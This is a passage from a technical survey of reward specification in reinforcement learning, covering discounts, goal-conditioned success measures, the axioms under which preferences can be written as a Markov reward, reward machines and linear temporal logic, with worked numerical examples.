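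With the utility from their experiments, e raised to the power of −0.1 times the cost, and a cost of 1 per step, the three routes score as follows:

A: 0.37 + K

B: 0.81 + 0.9K

C: 0.51 + K

Route B is better if K is below about 3, and route C is better above that. So at K = 2 the robot takes a 10% risk of never arriving, even though every success outranks every failure. Ranking the outcomes, like any ordering of trajectories, doesn't determine how much risk to accept for a quicker arrival. One advantage of the bonus over the discount is that at K = 9 or more, a route with a 90% chance of arrival can't beat a certain one, however long the certain one is. But with the bonus, the best action depends on the cost so far, so the policy has to keep track of it.

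### Reaching a goal without touching anything bad

Many goals require an agent to reach one state while avoiding others. In an example from Littman and colleagues, an agent must reach a goal without entering a bad state, such as a collision with a table. One action takes the agent through a bad state for one step and then to the goal. The other avoids bad states with probability 1 − p, but with probability p the agent gets stuck in one forever. The second action is better for every p below 1 because the first never succeeds.

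In this example, the discount is 0.8, the reward for reaching the goal is 1, and the penalty for each step in a bad state is r. If p is 0.1, any r above 0.16 makes the second action optimal. If p is 0.3, no value of r does. Getting stuck counts as 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 discounted steps in a bad state, so when p is 0.3 the second action has an expected 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 such steps, against 1 for the first. Raising the penalty therefore only makes the right action look worse. The reward function that worked in one environment fails in another that differs only in how slippery the floor is.

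Littman and colleagues solve this by having the agent remember whether it has already entered a bad state, and penalising only the first entry. White's transition-based discounts need no memory, because they replace the penalty with a discount of 0 on entering a bad state. The first action then has a return of 0, because the reward at the goal comes after the discount of 0, and the second has a return of 0.8 × (1 − p). The penalty fails in this example because the discount is fixed, and White's format is useful because it lets the discount vary.

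### What a goal leaves unsaid

A goal divides outcomes into successes and failures but does not rank the outcomes within either group. Wellman and Doyle (1991) argue in *Preferential Semantics for Goals* that a planner needs more information than this, because a goal alone gives it no way to choose between two plans that both succeed and no guidance when no plan is certain to succeed. In their example, a hungry monkey's goal is to have bananas. Two successes can differ in how long the monkey took, how good the bananas are and whether it slipped on a peel, and some successes are worse for the monkey than many failures.

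A reward function ranks all of these outcomes, whether or not the designer thought about them. In the grid with one goal square and one square on fire, which Abel and colleagues use, a reward of 1 on arrival at the goal makes walking into the fire and staying at the start equally bad. A penalty of 1 per step ranks the fire above staying, as the 0 and −1 reward did. To rank the fire last, the designer has to give it its own reward. With a reward of 1 for the goal, −1 for the fire, 0 for staying and no discount, risking the fire to reach the goal is better than staying whenever the chance of success is above one half. The fire's reward therefore ranks the failures and also sets how much risk is acceptable, neither of which is part of the instruction "reach the goal".

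Rewards must also put numbers on side effects, and Littman and colleagues note that "putting a meaningful dollar figure on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork" is difficult. Wellman and Doyle avoid this by reading a goal as a preference with all else equal. The monkey prefers an outcome with bananas to the same outcome without them, and the goal doesn't specify how many slips the bananas are worth. This reading is more faithful to most instructions, but it isn't enough for an agent to choose between plans that differ in more than one respect. Whether something counts as a goal also depends on how one divides up outcomes. For someone who likes wearing a raincoat only in the rain, "wearing a raincoat" is a goal under some descriptions of the world but not others.

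A goal of reaching a state also doesn't specify what should happen after arrival. A discount of 0 at the goal likewise excludes all later rewards from the return. White's taxi example shows the problem with this, because the taxi picked up its passenger while facing the wrong way.

### Target distributions and images

A goal can also say how often each state should occur. Abel and colleagues mention work by Hafner and others that defines tasks as minimising the distance to a target distribution. Write d(s) for the share of its discounted time that the agent spends in state s, and p(s) for the share it should spend there. A common measure of distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

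Σ d(s) · log d(s) − Σ d(s) · log p(s)

Minimising the second part is the same as maximising an ordinary reward of log p(s) in each state. The first part is smallest when the agent spreads its time evenly, and no Markov reward can reproduce it because it isn't linear in d. The same formula, applied to the two actions in the knocking example with a target of half knocking and half waiting, penalises always knocking, whereas any Markov reward that makes an even mixture optimal also makes always knocking optimal. But the formula still can't distinguish the agent that tosses a coin at every step from the one that tosses it only once.

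Reaching one state is almost a special case. In an environment with 100 states, a target that puts 99% on the goal and spreads the rest evenly over the other states gives a reward of −0.01 at the goal and −9.2 everywhere else. Apart from the term that favours spreading out, this is the step penalty on a different scale.

A goal can also be given as an image of the desired result, which requires a rule for what counts as a match. *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025), on robots that act on camera images and instructions, gives a reward of 1 if a representation of the current state is within a tolerance ε of the goal. The same rule would work for a goal image if the representation came from the camera. The choice of representation would then determine much of what the robot has to achieve. For example, the robot must also match the lighting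 if the representation records it. If the representation leaves out whether a cup is full, the robot can earn the reward with an empty cup even when the goal image shows a full one.

### How recent methods define success

Most current work on goals trains a single policy that takes the goal as an input, an approach called goal-conditioned reinforcement learning. Papers on this approach use the same terms but define success differently. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) distinguishes two interpretations of the values that such methods learn. The values can measure distance as the expected number of steps to the goal, in which case the trajectory ends when the agent arrives, or they can measure how likely the agent is to be at the goal in the future, in which case the trajectory need not end.

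Several papers take the second reading. *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (2026) rewards the agent whenever its next state is the goal, so the value is proportional to the discounted time spent there. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) uses the probability of reaching the goal at the next step as the reward, and describes its objective as maximising the probability of reaching the goal in the future. *ViSA* (2026) uses the same reward up to a constant factor.

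This quantity is the probability of being at the goal at one random moment, with earlier moments more likely, rather than the probability of ever reaching it. Suppose one robot crosses the goal at step 1 and never returns, while another arrives at step 10 and stays. Both are certain to reach the goal. At a discount of 0.9, the first is there at the random moment with probability 0.09 and the second with probability 0.35. If only the first arrival counts, the order reverses, with values of 0.90 and 0.35. If a robot can stop at the goal and stay there, a policy that is best by time spent at the goal is also best by first arrival, which may be why papers switch between the two measures so freely. The measures can still rank other policies differently, as they do here. *GCHR* (2025) defines both, with a reward at every step spent at the goal and a separate measure for the first arrival.

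*Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) uses another definition, in which each attempt has a fixed number of steps. With a limit of 15 steps, the three routes succeed with probabilities of 1, 0.9 and 0.5. Route C comes last, although it ties for first when time is unlimited.

Researchers may also train an agent on one definition of the goal and report results on another. *Improving Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via Selective Reward Stimulation* (2026) notes that many benchmarks score success as 0 or 1, but it uses a discounted penalty of 1 per step. At a discount of 0.9, an agent that optimised this penalty perfectly would choose route B and succeed 90% of the time, although route A always succeeds. On a benchmark, the missing 10% would look like a failure of learning, even though the agent did what its reward specified.

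## When preferences can be written as a reward

A reward function determines how any two outcomes compare, whereas a goal leaves many comparisons open. Even if a designer can say which of any two outcomes, or gambles between outcomes, is better, there may be no reward function that agrees with this ranking. Bowling and colleagues prove that one exists exactly when the ranking satisfies five axioms. Four come from the expected utility theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. The fifth concerns time and leads to the same kind of discount that White proposed on practical grounds.

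### Goals as preferences over histories

Bowling and colleagues define a history as a finite sequence of observations and actions, and a goal as a preference relation over lotteries, which are probability distributions over histories. The relation doesn't depend on the environment, which determines only which histories are possible and how likely they are under each policy. A reward function that matches the relation therefore works in every environment with the same observations and actions. Abel and colleagues had asked the narrower question of whether a suitable reward exists in one given environment.

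Starting from preferences over histories removes one of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples, in which the desired policy ties with another that differs only in a state the agent never reaches. Both policies produce the same histories, so no preference over histories can distinguish them.

Bowling and colleagues count one policy as at least as good as another if, from some step onwards, its lottery over the histories produced so far is always at least as good. Abel and Ho point out that this is only one possible rule, and that the preference may go back and forth for a long time before it settles. Sometimes it never settles. Suppose rewards aren't discounted, and one policy earns 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on while another earns 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on. The first is ahead by 1 after every odd number of steps and behind by 1 after every even number, so neither ranks above the other. This doesn't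 affect the theorem, because Bowling and colleagues compare total rewards by the same rule.

### Four axioms that give a utility

A delivery robot might bring a parcel on time, bring it late or break it. The four classical axioms constrain how the robot's designer ranks lotteries over these outcomes.

- Completeness: the designer can compare any two lotteries, and may be indifferent between them.
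- Transitivity: if one lottery is at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better. If on time is better than late, it is still better when both come with the same 20% chance of a broken parcel.
- Continuity: there is a break-even point. For some probability p, a late parcel is exactly as good as a gamble that delivers on time with probability p and breaks the parcel otherwise.

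A designer can violate transitivity without noticing. Suppose they compare three routes on speed, noise and safety, and prefer whichever route wins on two of the three. From best to worst, the routes rank X, Z, Y on speed; Y, X, Z on noise; and Z, Y, X on safety. Then Y beats X on noise and safety, Z beats Y on speed and safety, and X beats Z on speed and noise.

When all four axioms hold, the break-even points determine the utilities, as Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh illustrate. The best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst has a utility of 0. If the designer's break-even point for a late parcel is 0.7, lateness has a utility of 0.7. A lottery's utility is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by probability, so an even chance of on time and late has a utility of 0.85. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such a utility exists if and only if the four axioms hold, and that only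 its zero point and scale are arbitrary.

When the outcomes are histories, the four axioms are enough to define a reward. At each step, the designer can give the agent a reward equal to the increase in utility, u(ht) − u(h), where h is the history before the latest transition t, and ht is the history including it. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. But each one depends on everything that has happened so far, so this isn't a Markov reward, and an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it.

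### The fifth axiom

Preferences can express how much better one thing is than another, even without numbers. If a designer prefers A to B by exactly as much as C to D, then u(A) − u(B) = u(C) − u(D), so u(A) + u(D) = u(B) + u(C). A fair coin toss between A and D is therefore as good as one between B and C. Unfair coins can express ratios of these differences in the same way.

Bowling and colleagues use this device in the axiom they call temporal γ-indifference. Write tA for a transition t followed by a history drawn from A, and ~ for indifference. Each transition t must have a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all lotteries A and B,

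1/(1 + γ(t)) · tA + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) · B ~ 1/(1 + γ(t)) · tB + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) · A

Putting t first multiplies the difference between A and B by γ(t). If γ(t) is 1, the gamble is a fair coin toss, and the designer doesn't care which of the two histories t comes before. If γ(t) is 0, the designer is indifferent between tA and tB, so nothing after t matters and t ends the episode.

The reward follows in a few lines. Since utility is linear in probabilities, one can replace each lottery by its utility and multiply by 1 + γ(t):

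u(tA) + γ(t)u(B) = u(tB) + γ(t)u(A)

u(tA) − u(tB) = γ(t) · (u(A) − u(B))

u(tA) − γ(t)u(A) = u(tB) − γ(t)u(B)

The left side of the last line involves only A and the right side only B, yet they are equal for every A and B. The quantity therefore depends on t alone. Call it r(t), and the result is

u(tA) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A)

Applying this to each transition in turn gives r₀ + γ₀r₁ + γ₀γ₁r₂ + …, which is White's return. Conversely, any Markov reward with such a discount produces preferences that satisfy all five axioms.

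For example, let A be worth 10 and B worth 4, and let t have a reward of 1 and a discount of 0.5. Then tA is worth 6 and tB is worth 3, so t halves the difference in value between the two outcomes from 6 to 3. With weights of two thirds and one third, both gambles in the axiom are worth 16/3.

The preferences determine the discount, so the designer cannot choose it for convenience. The preferences also determine the reward, up to a positive scale factor. Bowling and colleagues set the utility of the empty history to 0, so r(t) measures how much better it is for t to happen than for nothing to happen. Adding a constant to every reward can therefore change the task.

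The axiom also explains another of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples, in which the designer wants the agent to take action 2 in the second state if it took action 1 in the first, and action 1 if it took action 2. Under the fifth axiom, an earlier transition can shrink or remove the difference between two continuations but can't reverse it, as this example requires. Bowling and colleagues note that recording the earlier action in the state resolves the problem.

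For preferences over histories, the theorem's axioms are both necessary and sufficient. For preferences over policies, which is how Abel and Ho restate the theorem, the axioms are sufficient but not necessary. For example, a designer could add the same bonus to every three-step history. Every policy produces a three-step history after three steps, so the bonus wouldn't change how any two policies compare in the long run, but it would break the fifth axiom.

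### A multiplier, a discount or a plain sum

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had shown a year earlier that adding different axioms to the four classical ones leads to different kinds of return. Here h is the history that follows t.

| Added axiom | What it requires | Utility of t followed by h |
|---|---|---|
| Memorylessness | Earlier events never change which continuation is better | r(t) + m(t)u(h), with any m(t) above 0 |
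| Temporal γ-indifference | Each transition multiplies differences between continuations by a fixed factor of at most 1 | r(t) + γ(t)u(h) |
| Additivity | Earlier events never change how much better a continuation is | r(t) + u(h) |
| Path-obliviousness | Only the first and last states matter | φ(last state) − φ(first state), for some function φ |

Suppose someone prefers the train to the bus in the morning, and the museum to the park in the afternoon. Under memorylessness, they may still prefer bus and park to train and museum. For example, say the museum is worth 2 and the park 1, and each morning choice has its own reward and a multiplier on the afternoon's value. If the train has a reward of 1 and a multiplier of 0.1, train and museum total 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.2. If the bus has a reward of 0 and a multiplier of 5, bus and park total 0 + 5 × 1 = 5. Additivity rules out this reversal. Path-obliviousness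 is even stricter, and suits chess, where only the final position counts, but not figure skating.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh conclude that the reward hypothesis requires additivity, whereas Bowling and colleagues conclude that a weaker axiom is enough. They disagree about what "cumulative sum" means. Sutton's wording doesn't include a discount, which favours the stricter reading. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh can still represent a fixed discount as a fixed chance of stopping at each step, but this puts part of the task into the environment, which White's format was meant to avoid.

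Bowling and colleagues also claim that memorylessness is equivalent to their own axiom when γ(t) can be any non-negative number, but their proof assumes that γ(t) is positive, and the equivalence fails at 0. A transition with γ(t) = 0 ends the episode and makes all continuations equally good, while memorylessness requires the better one to stay better. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, repair memorylessness by letting each event either preserve all comparisons between continuations or make all continuations equally good.

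### Pitis and discounts above 1

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, had already derived a varying discount from axioms about preferences. The paper's example is an agent that walks along a cliff forever on one of three parallel paths. It can jump down a level but never climb back up. Staying on the low path is worth 100, the high path 50 and the middle path 0. Pitis also assigns utilities to plans that change paths, then fits rewards with a fixed discount of 0.9 to the optimal behaviour. Under these rewards the high path is worth −30 and the middle path −20, so the middle path now ranks above the high path. The same reversal happens at every fixed discount below 1.

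The following utilities reproduce these figures. If jumping from the middle path to the low one is worth 80 now and 70 after one more step, then with a discount of 0.9 that extra step must have a reward of 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2. Repeating it forever is worth −2/(1 − 0.9) = −20. If heading down from the high path is worth 70 now and 60 after one more step, a step on the high path has a reward of −3, and staying there forever is worth −30. A varying discount fits all these utilities if each step on the middle path has a reward of 0 and a discount of 0.875, and each step on the high path has a reward of 25 and a discount of 0.5.

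Pitis ranks "prospects", which combine a starting state with a policy. A trajectory alone doesn't show what the agent risked, for instance if it passed a dangerous region and happened not to slip into it. The most important addition to the classical axioms is dynamic consistency, which requires a plan that is better before an action to remain better just after it. The resulting utility is again a reward plus a multiple of future utility, but the multiple may exceed 1 as long as future utility is discounted in the long run.

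Earlier work in economics had derived the same kind of formula from axioms, but with the discount capped at 1. If an action had a discount of 2 and the agent could repeat it forever, taking it n times before each of two continuations would multiply the difference in their values by 2ⁿ, which grows without limit. Pitis answers that such sequences may be impossible, and that a chess program, for example, doesn't need to evaluate opening with the same pawn move repeatedly. This answer is convincing for something that can happen only once, such as entering a bonus round in which points count double. Bowling and colleagues' axiom excludes a discount of 2, but a designer can get the same effect by recording the bonus round in the state and doubling the rewards there.

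The later theorem, by Bowling and colleagues, also requires preferences over all finite histories, including some that cannot occur in a given environment. If the axioms fail only for those histories, a reward that works in that environment can still exist.

Pitis also proves that a fixed discount is enough for optimal behaviour. Let U*(s, a) be the utility of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and U*(s′) the utility of acting optimally from the next state. For any fixed γ below 1, the reward

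R(s, a) = U*(s, a) − γ · E[U*(s′)]

has the same optimal policy and the same optimal values as the original preferences. Pitis calls the result the optimizing MDP. The rewards of −2 and −3 on the cliff are an example, and they show its weakness, because the model can rank suboptimal policies in the wrong order. Writing it down also requires the optimal utilities, so it is as impractical a specification as a reward of 0 for each correct action and −1 for each wrong one.

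### Do real goals satisfy the axioms?

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* uses the theorem to object that anyone who writes down a Markov reward assumes their goal obeys all five axioms, and should check whether it does. The paper's main example concerns completeness. Some values, such as happiness and justice, may not be comparable at all, and it is unclear what common scale could measure both a walk on the beach and a breakfast.

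A small improvement to one option can distinguish incomparability from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between the walk and the breakfast should prefer the walk once it comes with a free coffee. If they still don't prefer either, no utility function can represent their preferences, because the coffee would raise the walk's utility above the breakfast's. The designer of a care robot who can't weigh a patient's privacy against their safety may be in this position, but a reward function would still set an exchange rate between the two. Bowling and colleagues acknowledge the issue and point to alternative axioms without completeness, which the economist Robert Aumann developed in 1962.

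Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, accept the theorem but argue that living things violate its premises. They write that evolution provides no ranking of grass against grasshoppers, and that an organism's ultimate goal is to stay viable, which is a threshold to meet and not a quantity to maximise. But a threshold doesn't show that preferences are incomplete, because "viable is better than not viable, and nothing else matters" is a complete ranking with two levels. The lack of an evolutionary ranking of species also seems a weak reason to think that any particular organism or designer has incomplete preferences. Their argument against independence, which treats bodily needs as limits on risk, is stronger because constraints on expected costs can violate that axiom.

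Human choices also conflict with independence. In Maurice Allais's paradox, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer the gamble if an 89% chance of $1 million becomes an 89% chance of nothing in both options. Under independence, this shared change should not affect their preference.

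Bowling and colleagues respond to evidence of human irrationality by distinguishing between expressing a goal and how people behave when pursuing it. This works for mistakes, since a chess player who blunders still wants to win. It works less well for Allais's choices, in which people directly report what they want and may stand by both answers. The theorem assumes that a designer can state the goal rationally, so the response mostly repeats that assumption.

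Preferences can also change as time passes. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, someone prefers $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days, but after 100 days would rather take the $100 immediately than wait another day for $110. No single set of preferences that satisfies independence allows this reversal. If a designer learned rewards by asking this person to compare outcomes, the rewards would depend on when the designer asked.

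Continuity fails for anyone who thinks that no benefit justifies any chance of a catastrophe, because there is no break-even point. Shakerinava and colleagues show that without this axiom, utility becomes a list of numbers, compared by the first entry, with each later entry used only if the earlier ones tie. The formula for the return keeps its form, with a matrix in place of the discount. In their four-step example, some moves carry a 10% risk of an unsafe outcome. The agent gives up a high reward to reduce this risk, and pursues reward only where both directions are equally safe. Such ties may be rare outside small examples. If every action carries a slightly different risk, the agent minimises risk and ignores reward.

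The designer and the agent may also observe different things. Bowling and colleagues then apply the axioms to the designer's observations, so the reward may depend on facts that the agent can't see. To keep the usual interface of one number per step, they have the designer send rewards that are already discounted. At a discount of 0.9, the same event gives a reward of 1 at the first step and 0.35 ten steps later. From the agent's side, the reward is therefore no longer Markov, although the theorem was meant to guarantee a Markov reward. Sending the reward and discount separately, as in White's format, avoids this problem, and Bowling and colleagues mention it as an alternative.

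*Three Dogmas* recommends that we "embrace nuance" rather than abandon rewards. This means knowing what we give up by writing a reward function and staying open to other ways to describe goals, including constraints and logical formulas. It adds that preferences are also only one way to describe goals. The advice is reasonable, and designers can apply it by checking the axioms one at a time.

### Returns that are not sums

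Several recent papers replace the sum of rewards with other ways of combining them. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the reward function unchanged but combines rewards using other rules that can be computed recursively. For the discounted maximum, the agent takes the larger of the current reward and γ times the discounted maximum of the later ones. For the mean, it tracks the number of rewards and their total, and divides the total by the number at the end. The paper also covers the minimum, the variance and the Sharpe ratio, a financial measure of return relative to volatility.

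The rule for combining rewards can change which behaviour is best. Of the reward sequences (3, 3, 3), (0, 8, 0) and (4, 4), the first has the highest sum, the second the highest maximum and the third the highest mean. In drug discovery, one excellent compound is worth more than many mediocre ones, so the maximum may be closer to what the designer wants.

The expected maximum reward satisfies the four classical axioms but not the fifth. If a reward of 5 comes first, histories with maxima of 3 and 1 become equally good, but histories with maxima of 8 and 6 still differ by 2, so no single discount fits. The best action can also depend on the past. An agent that has already earned 5 should prefer an even chance of 0 or 8 to a certain 4.5, because its expected maximum is then 6.5 instead of 5, whereas an agent that has earned nothing should take the 4.5. Tang and colleagues keep the original states,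 which don't distinguish these two agents. If the state records the best reward so far, an ordinary sum of rewards can express the same objective, because the designer can reward the agent for each increase in the maximum.

*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adapts the fifth axiom to goals that depend on the whole distribution of returns, with a fixed discount γ. Two equally good returns must remain equally good when both are multiplied by γ. Someone who only wants a return of at least 10 violates this condition. Guaranteed returns of 10 and 12 are equally good to them, but multiplying by a discount of 0.9 gives 9 and 10.8, and only the second is enough. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) allows preferences at each step to depend on the history so far. Its axioms include a complete and transitive ranking,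 continuity and dynamic consistency, but not independence.

### Finding the reward and learning from it

The theorem proves that a reward exists, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can find it. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm for a designer who can answer every question about their preferences. The designer ranks short histories, each consisting of a single transition or the same transition repeated twice. For each history, the algorithm finds the gamble between the best and worst histories that the designer considers equally good, then uses the odds of these gambles to calculate the rewards and discounts. With 1,000 observations and 10 actions, the designer would have to rank about 20,000 histories and judge a gamble precisely for each. A robot with a camera has far too many possible observations for this to be feasible.

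The algorithm also can't determine a transition's discount when its reward is 0. It uses the value of making the transition twice in a row, r(t) + γ(t)r(t), which doesn't depend on γ(t) if r(t) is 0. When a task rewards only arrival at a goal, every earlier step has a reward of 0, so the algorithm can't determine most of the discounts. The designer would have to compare sequences in which those steps are followed by a transition with a nonzero reward.

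The theorem also does not guarantee that an agent can learn from the reward. A reward on arrival and a penalty per step can specify the same task, yet one can be far easier to learn from. A designer who starts from preferences over histories cannot choose between them, because those preferences fix the reward up to scale. A designer who cares only about the ranking of policies in one environment has more rewards to choose from, and can pick one that the agent will learn from sooner.

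## Tasks that depend on what happened earlier

When a designer ranks policies in one environment, many rewards can often produce that ranking, but for some rankings no Markov reward exists. In the most interesting of these, the right action in one state depends on what the agent does in another. Adding memory to the state usually solves the problem. Reward machines and formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL) are two standard ways to specify what the agent must remember.

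### Doing opposite things in two states

Abel and colleagues give a simple example. An agent moves back and forth between a left state and a right state, whichever of the two available actions it takes. Alice, the designer, wants it to choose opposite actions in the two states. If π₁₂ is the policy that takes action 1 on the left and action 2 on the right, and the other policies are named the same way, then Alice accepts π₁₂ and π₂₁ but rejects π₁₁ and π₂₂.

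All four policies visit the states equally often. Let L and R be the discounted numbers of visits to the left and right states, x₁ and x₂ the rewards for the two actions on the left, and y₁ and y₂ the rewards on the right. Then

J(π₁₂) + J(π₂₁) = (L·x₁ + R·y₂) + (L·x₂ + R·y₁)

J(π₁₁) + J(π₂₂) = (L·x₁ + R·y₁) + (L·x₂ + R·y₂)

Both sums contain the same four terms, so they are equal. But if both acceptable policies had higher expected returns than both unacceptable ones, the first sum would be larger. So no Markov reward can express the task, even in the range version.

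Abel and colleagues add that changing the transition probabilities or the discount doesn't help. One can turn any policy into an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, without ever lowering its expected return. Such changes can also turn any optimal policy into any other. Since π₁₂ and π₂₁ differ in both states, changing one into the other this way must produce π₁₁ or π₂₂ in between, so at least one unacceptable policy is as good as one of the acceptable ones. The same argument covers White's transition-based discounts, so a varying discount doesn't help here, although in the knocking example it could distinguish two agents that a fixed discount could not.

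If changing the action in one state at a time can't connect all the acceptable policies without passing through an unacceptable one, no Markov reward can express the task. This rules out "always move in the same direction" on a grid, because the four acceptable policies (always left, right, up or down) differ in every square.

In Abel and colleagues' other counterexample, which Bowling and colleagues call the steady-state type, two policies differ only in a state the agent never reaches. The counterexample seems harmless in practice, since nobody could observe the difference the designer wants to reward.

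### How common are such tasks?

Abel and colleagues' linear program is fast because it compares each acceptable policy only with its neighbours, the policies that differ from it in one state's action. With four states and three actions there are 81 deterministic policies, but each has only 8 neighbours. Alice may still have to supply a very long list of policies, since a complete ranking of the deterministic policies for 20 states and three actions has about 3.5 billion entries. Finding a reward becomes NP-hard if its values must come from a fixed, finite set, such as 0 and 1, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

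The method extends to several environments that share states and actions, and finds one reward that works in all of them if such a reward exists. But a task can have a suitable reward in each environment and still have no single reward that works in all of them. Abel and colleagues conclude that Alice must know precisely which environment Bob, the agent, will be in.

One experiment estimated how often a suitable reward exists, using 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each data point. The standard environment had four states, three actions and randomly chosen transitions. The experiment varied the numbers of states, actions and acceptable policies, the discount, the randomness of the transitions and how much the acceptable policies differed. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward. Suitable rewards existed more often for the range version than for the equal version,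 and they became rarer as the acceptable policies became more different.

The neighbour test predicts this last result. Two policies drawn at random from the 81 are neighbours only 10% of the time, so at least 90% of such pairs have no suitable reward. These experiments show that failures are not limited to a few contrived examples, but they don't measure how often real tasks fail, because designers don't choose acceptable policies at random.

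In a second experiment, the agent learned in the grid with one goal square and one square on fire, where each move had a 35% chance of going sideways. Alice accepted two very cautious policies, under which an agent next to the fire chooses a safe direction and relies on slipping to make progress. Abel and colleagues computed a reward for these policies and compared it with the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, averaging over 50 runs. With the computed reward, the agent quickly learned one of the acceptable policies exactly. With the usual reward, it fell slightly short of an exact match, because that reward makes slightly different policies optimal. The faster learning is unsurprising, since the computed reward was based on policies Alice had already accepted.

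### Adding memory

The two-state task becomes expressible if the designer adds the agent's last action in the left state to the state description. This splits the right state into two. The designer then gives a reward of 1 for action 2 in one of them and for action 1 in the other.

With memory, the agent can also follow new policies. It can take actions 1 and 2 on one lap and actions 2 and 1 on the next, which earns the full reward although it matches neither of Alice's two policies. If Alice wants the agent to stick to one choice, the state must record its first action permanently. Similarly, "always move in the same direction" needs a memory with five values, one for each direction and one for "no move yet", which makes the state space up to five times as large. The designer can then give a reward of −1 for every move in a different direction from the first.

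The reward machine, introduced by Toro Icarte and colleagues in 2018, is a standard way to write down such a memory. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) describes it as a summary of the history that matters for the reward. The machine has a finite set of states, one of which is the starting state, and two functions. The first determines the next machine state from the current one and the events that just occurred, and the second determines the reward. A separate labelling function specifies which events occur on each environment transition.

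For the instruction "fetch coffee, then take it to the office, and never break anything", the events are reaching the coffee machine, reaching the office and breaking something. If several events happen at once, breaking something takes precedence.

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee (start) | Coffee machine | Has coffee | 0 |
| No coffee (start) | Breakage | Failed | 0 |
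| No coffee (start) | Anything else | No coffee | 0 |
| Has coffee | Office | Done | 1 |
| Has coffee | Breakage | Failed | 0 |
| Has coffee | Anything else | Has coffee | 0 |

"Done" and "failed" both end the return, so their discount is 0. They correspond to the accepting and rejecting states in the definition that *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) uses.

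Suppose the robot works in a corridor of five squares, with the coffee machine at the left end, the office at the right end and the robot starting in the middle. Entering the office should earn 1 if the robot has coffee and 0 if it doesn't, but the transition between squares is the same either way, so a Markov reward on the squares alone can't distinguish the two cases. A policy that looks only at the current square also fails, because from the middle the robot should go left if it doesn't have coffee and right if it does.

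The solution is to treat each pair of a square and a machine state as one state. Moving from "fourth square, has coffee" to "office, done" is then a different transition from entering the office without coffee, so the reward is Markov again. At a discount of 0.9, the middle square has a value of 0.59 without coffee, six steps from success, and 0.9 with coffee, two steps from success. If the environment's state already records what the robot is carrying, the machine is unnecessary for this task.

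Alur, Bansal and colleagues give the general version of this construction in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*. Each policy on the pairs has the same expected return as the corresponding policy with memory in the original environment. The software only needs to update the machine state as events occur, so it doesn't need to know the transition probabilities.

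The machine represents the order of the errands correctly, but it doesn't make "never break anything" an absolute rule. If a shortcut saves two steps and has a 10% chance of breaking something, its value is 0.9 × 0.9³ = 0.66, which is higher than the longer route's 0.59, so the robot takes it. A reward of −1 for breakage would reverse this choice, but it would also set how bad a breakage is relative to finishing the errands, which isn't in the instruction.

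### The price of memory

Combining the environment with a machine multiplies their numbers of states. Ten errands in a fixed order need 11 machine states, one for each number of errands completed, from 0 to 10. If the robot can do them in any order, the machine must record which ones are done, which takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. In a building with 100 positions, that makes 102,400 combined states. The robot needs less experience than this number suggests, because its errands don't affect how it moves, so what it learns about the building applies in every machine state.

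The machine also depends on correct reports of events. If a sensor falsely reports coffee in 1% of steps, the chance of at least one false report over 50 steps is 39%. After such a report, the robot can walk to the office empty-handed and receive the full reward. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* addresses this kind of problem, as its title indicates.

An agent that can't see the machine state has to build its own memory, for instance with a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* distinguishes tasks in which the reward marks the steps that advance the memory from tasks in which it doesn't. The coffee task above is of the second kind, because picking up the coffee gives no reward. This probably makes the task harder to learn, since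 the agent gets no signal that the coffee is worth remembering until it completes a delivery.

Someone also has to write the reward machine, and recent work tries to automate this. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) infers the machine from recorded states, and *RM-VLM* (2026) builds it from visual input and a task description in ordinary language. Other work extends the format itself, including *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) and research on pushdown reward machines. A finite machine cannot count without limit, so it can't express "put back as many cups as you took" if the number of cups is unbounded. Pushdown reward machines are named after automata with an unlimited stack.

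### Linear temporal logic

LTL lets the designer state which trajectories are successful without writing a machine. A formula combines events using "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and four operators that refer to time: F (eventually), G (always), X (at the next step) and U (until). The formula is either true or false of a whole infinite trajectory, and the agent aims to maximise the probability that it is true.

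Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) write three standard control problems this way in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*. The first three rows of the table show these problems, and the fourth shows a simpler formula for comparison.

| Formula | Meaning | Can a finite trajectory prove it true? | Can a finite trajectory prove it false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| F goal | The car eventually reaches the goal | Yes | No |
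| G up | The pole always stays up | No | Yes |
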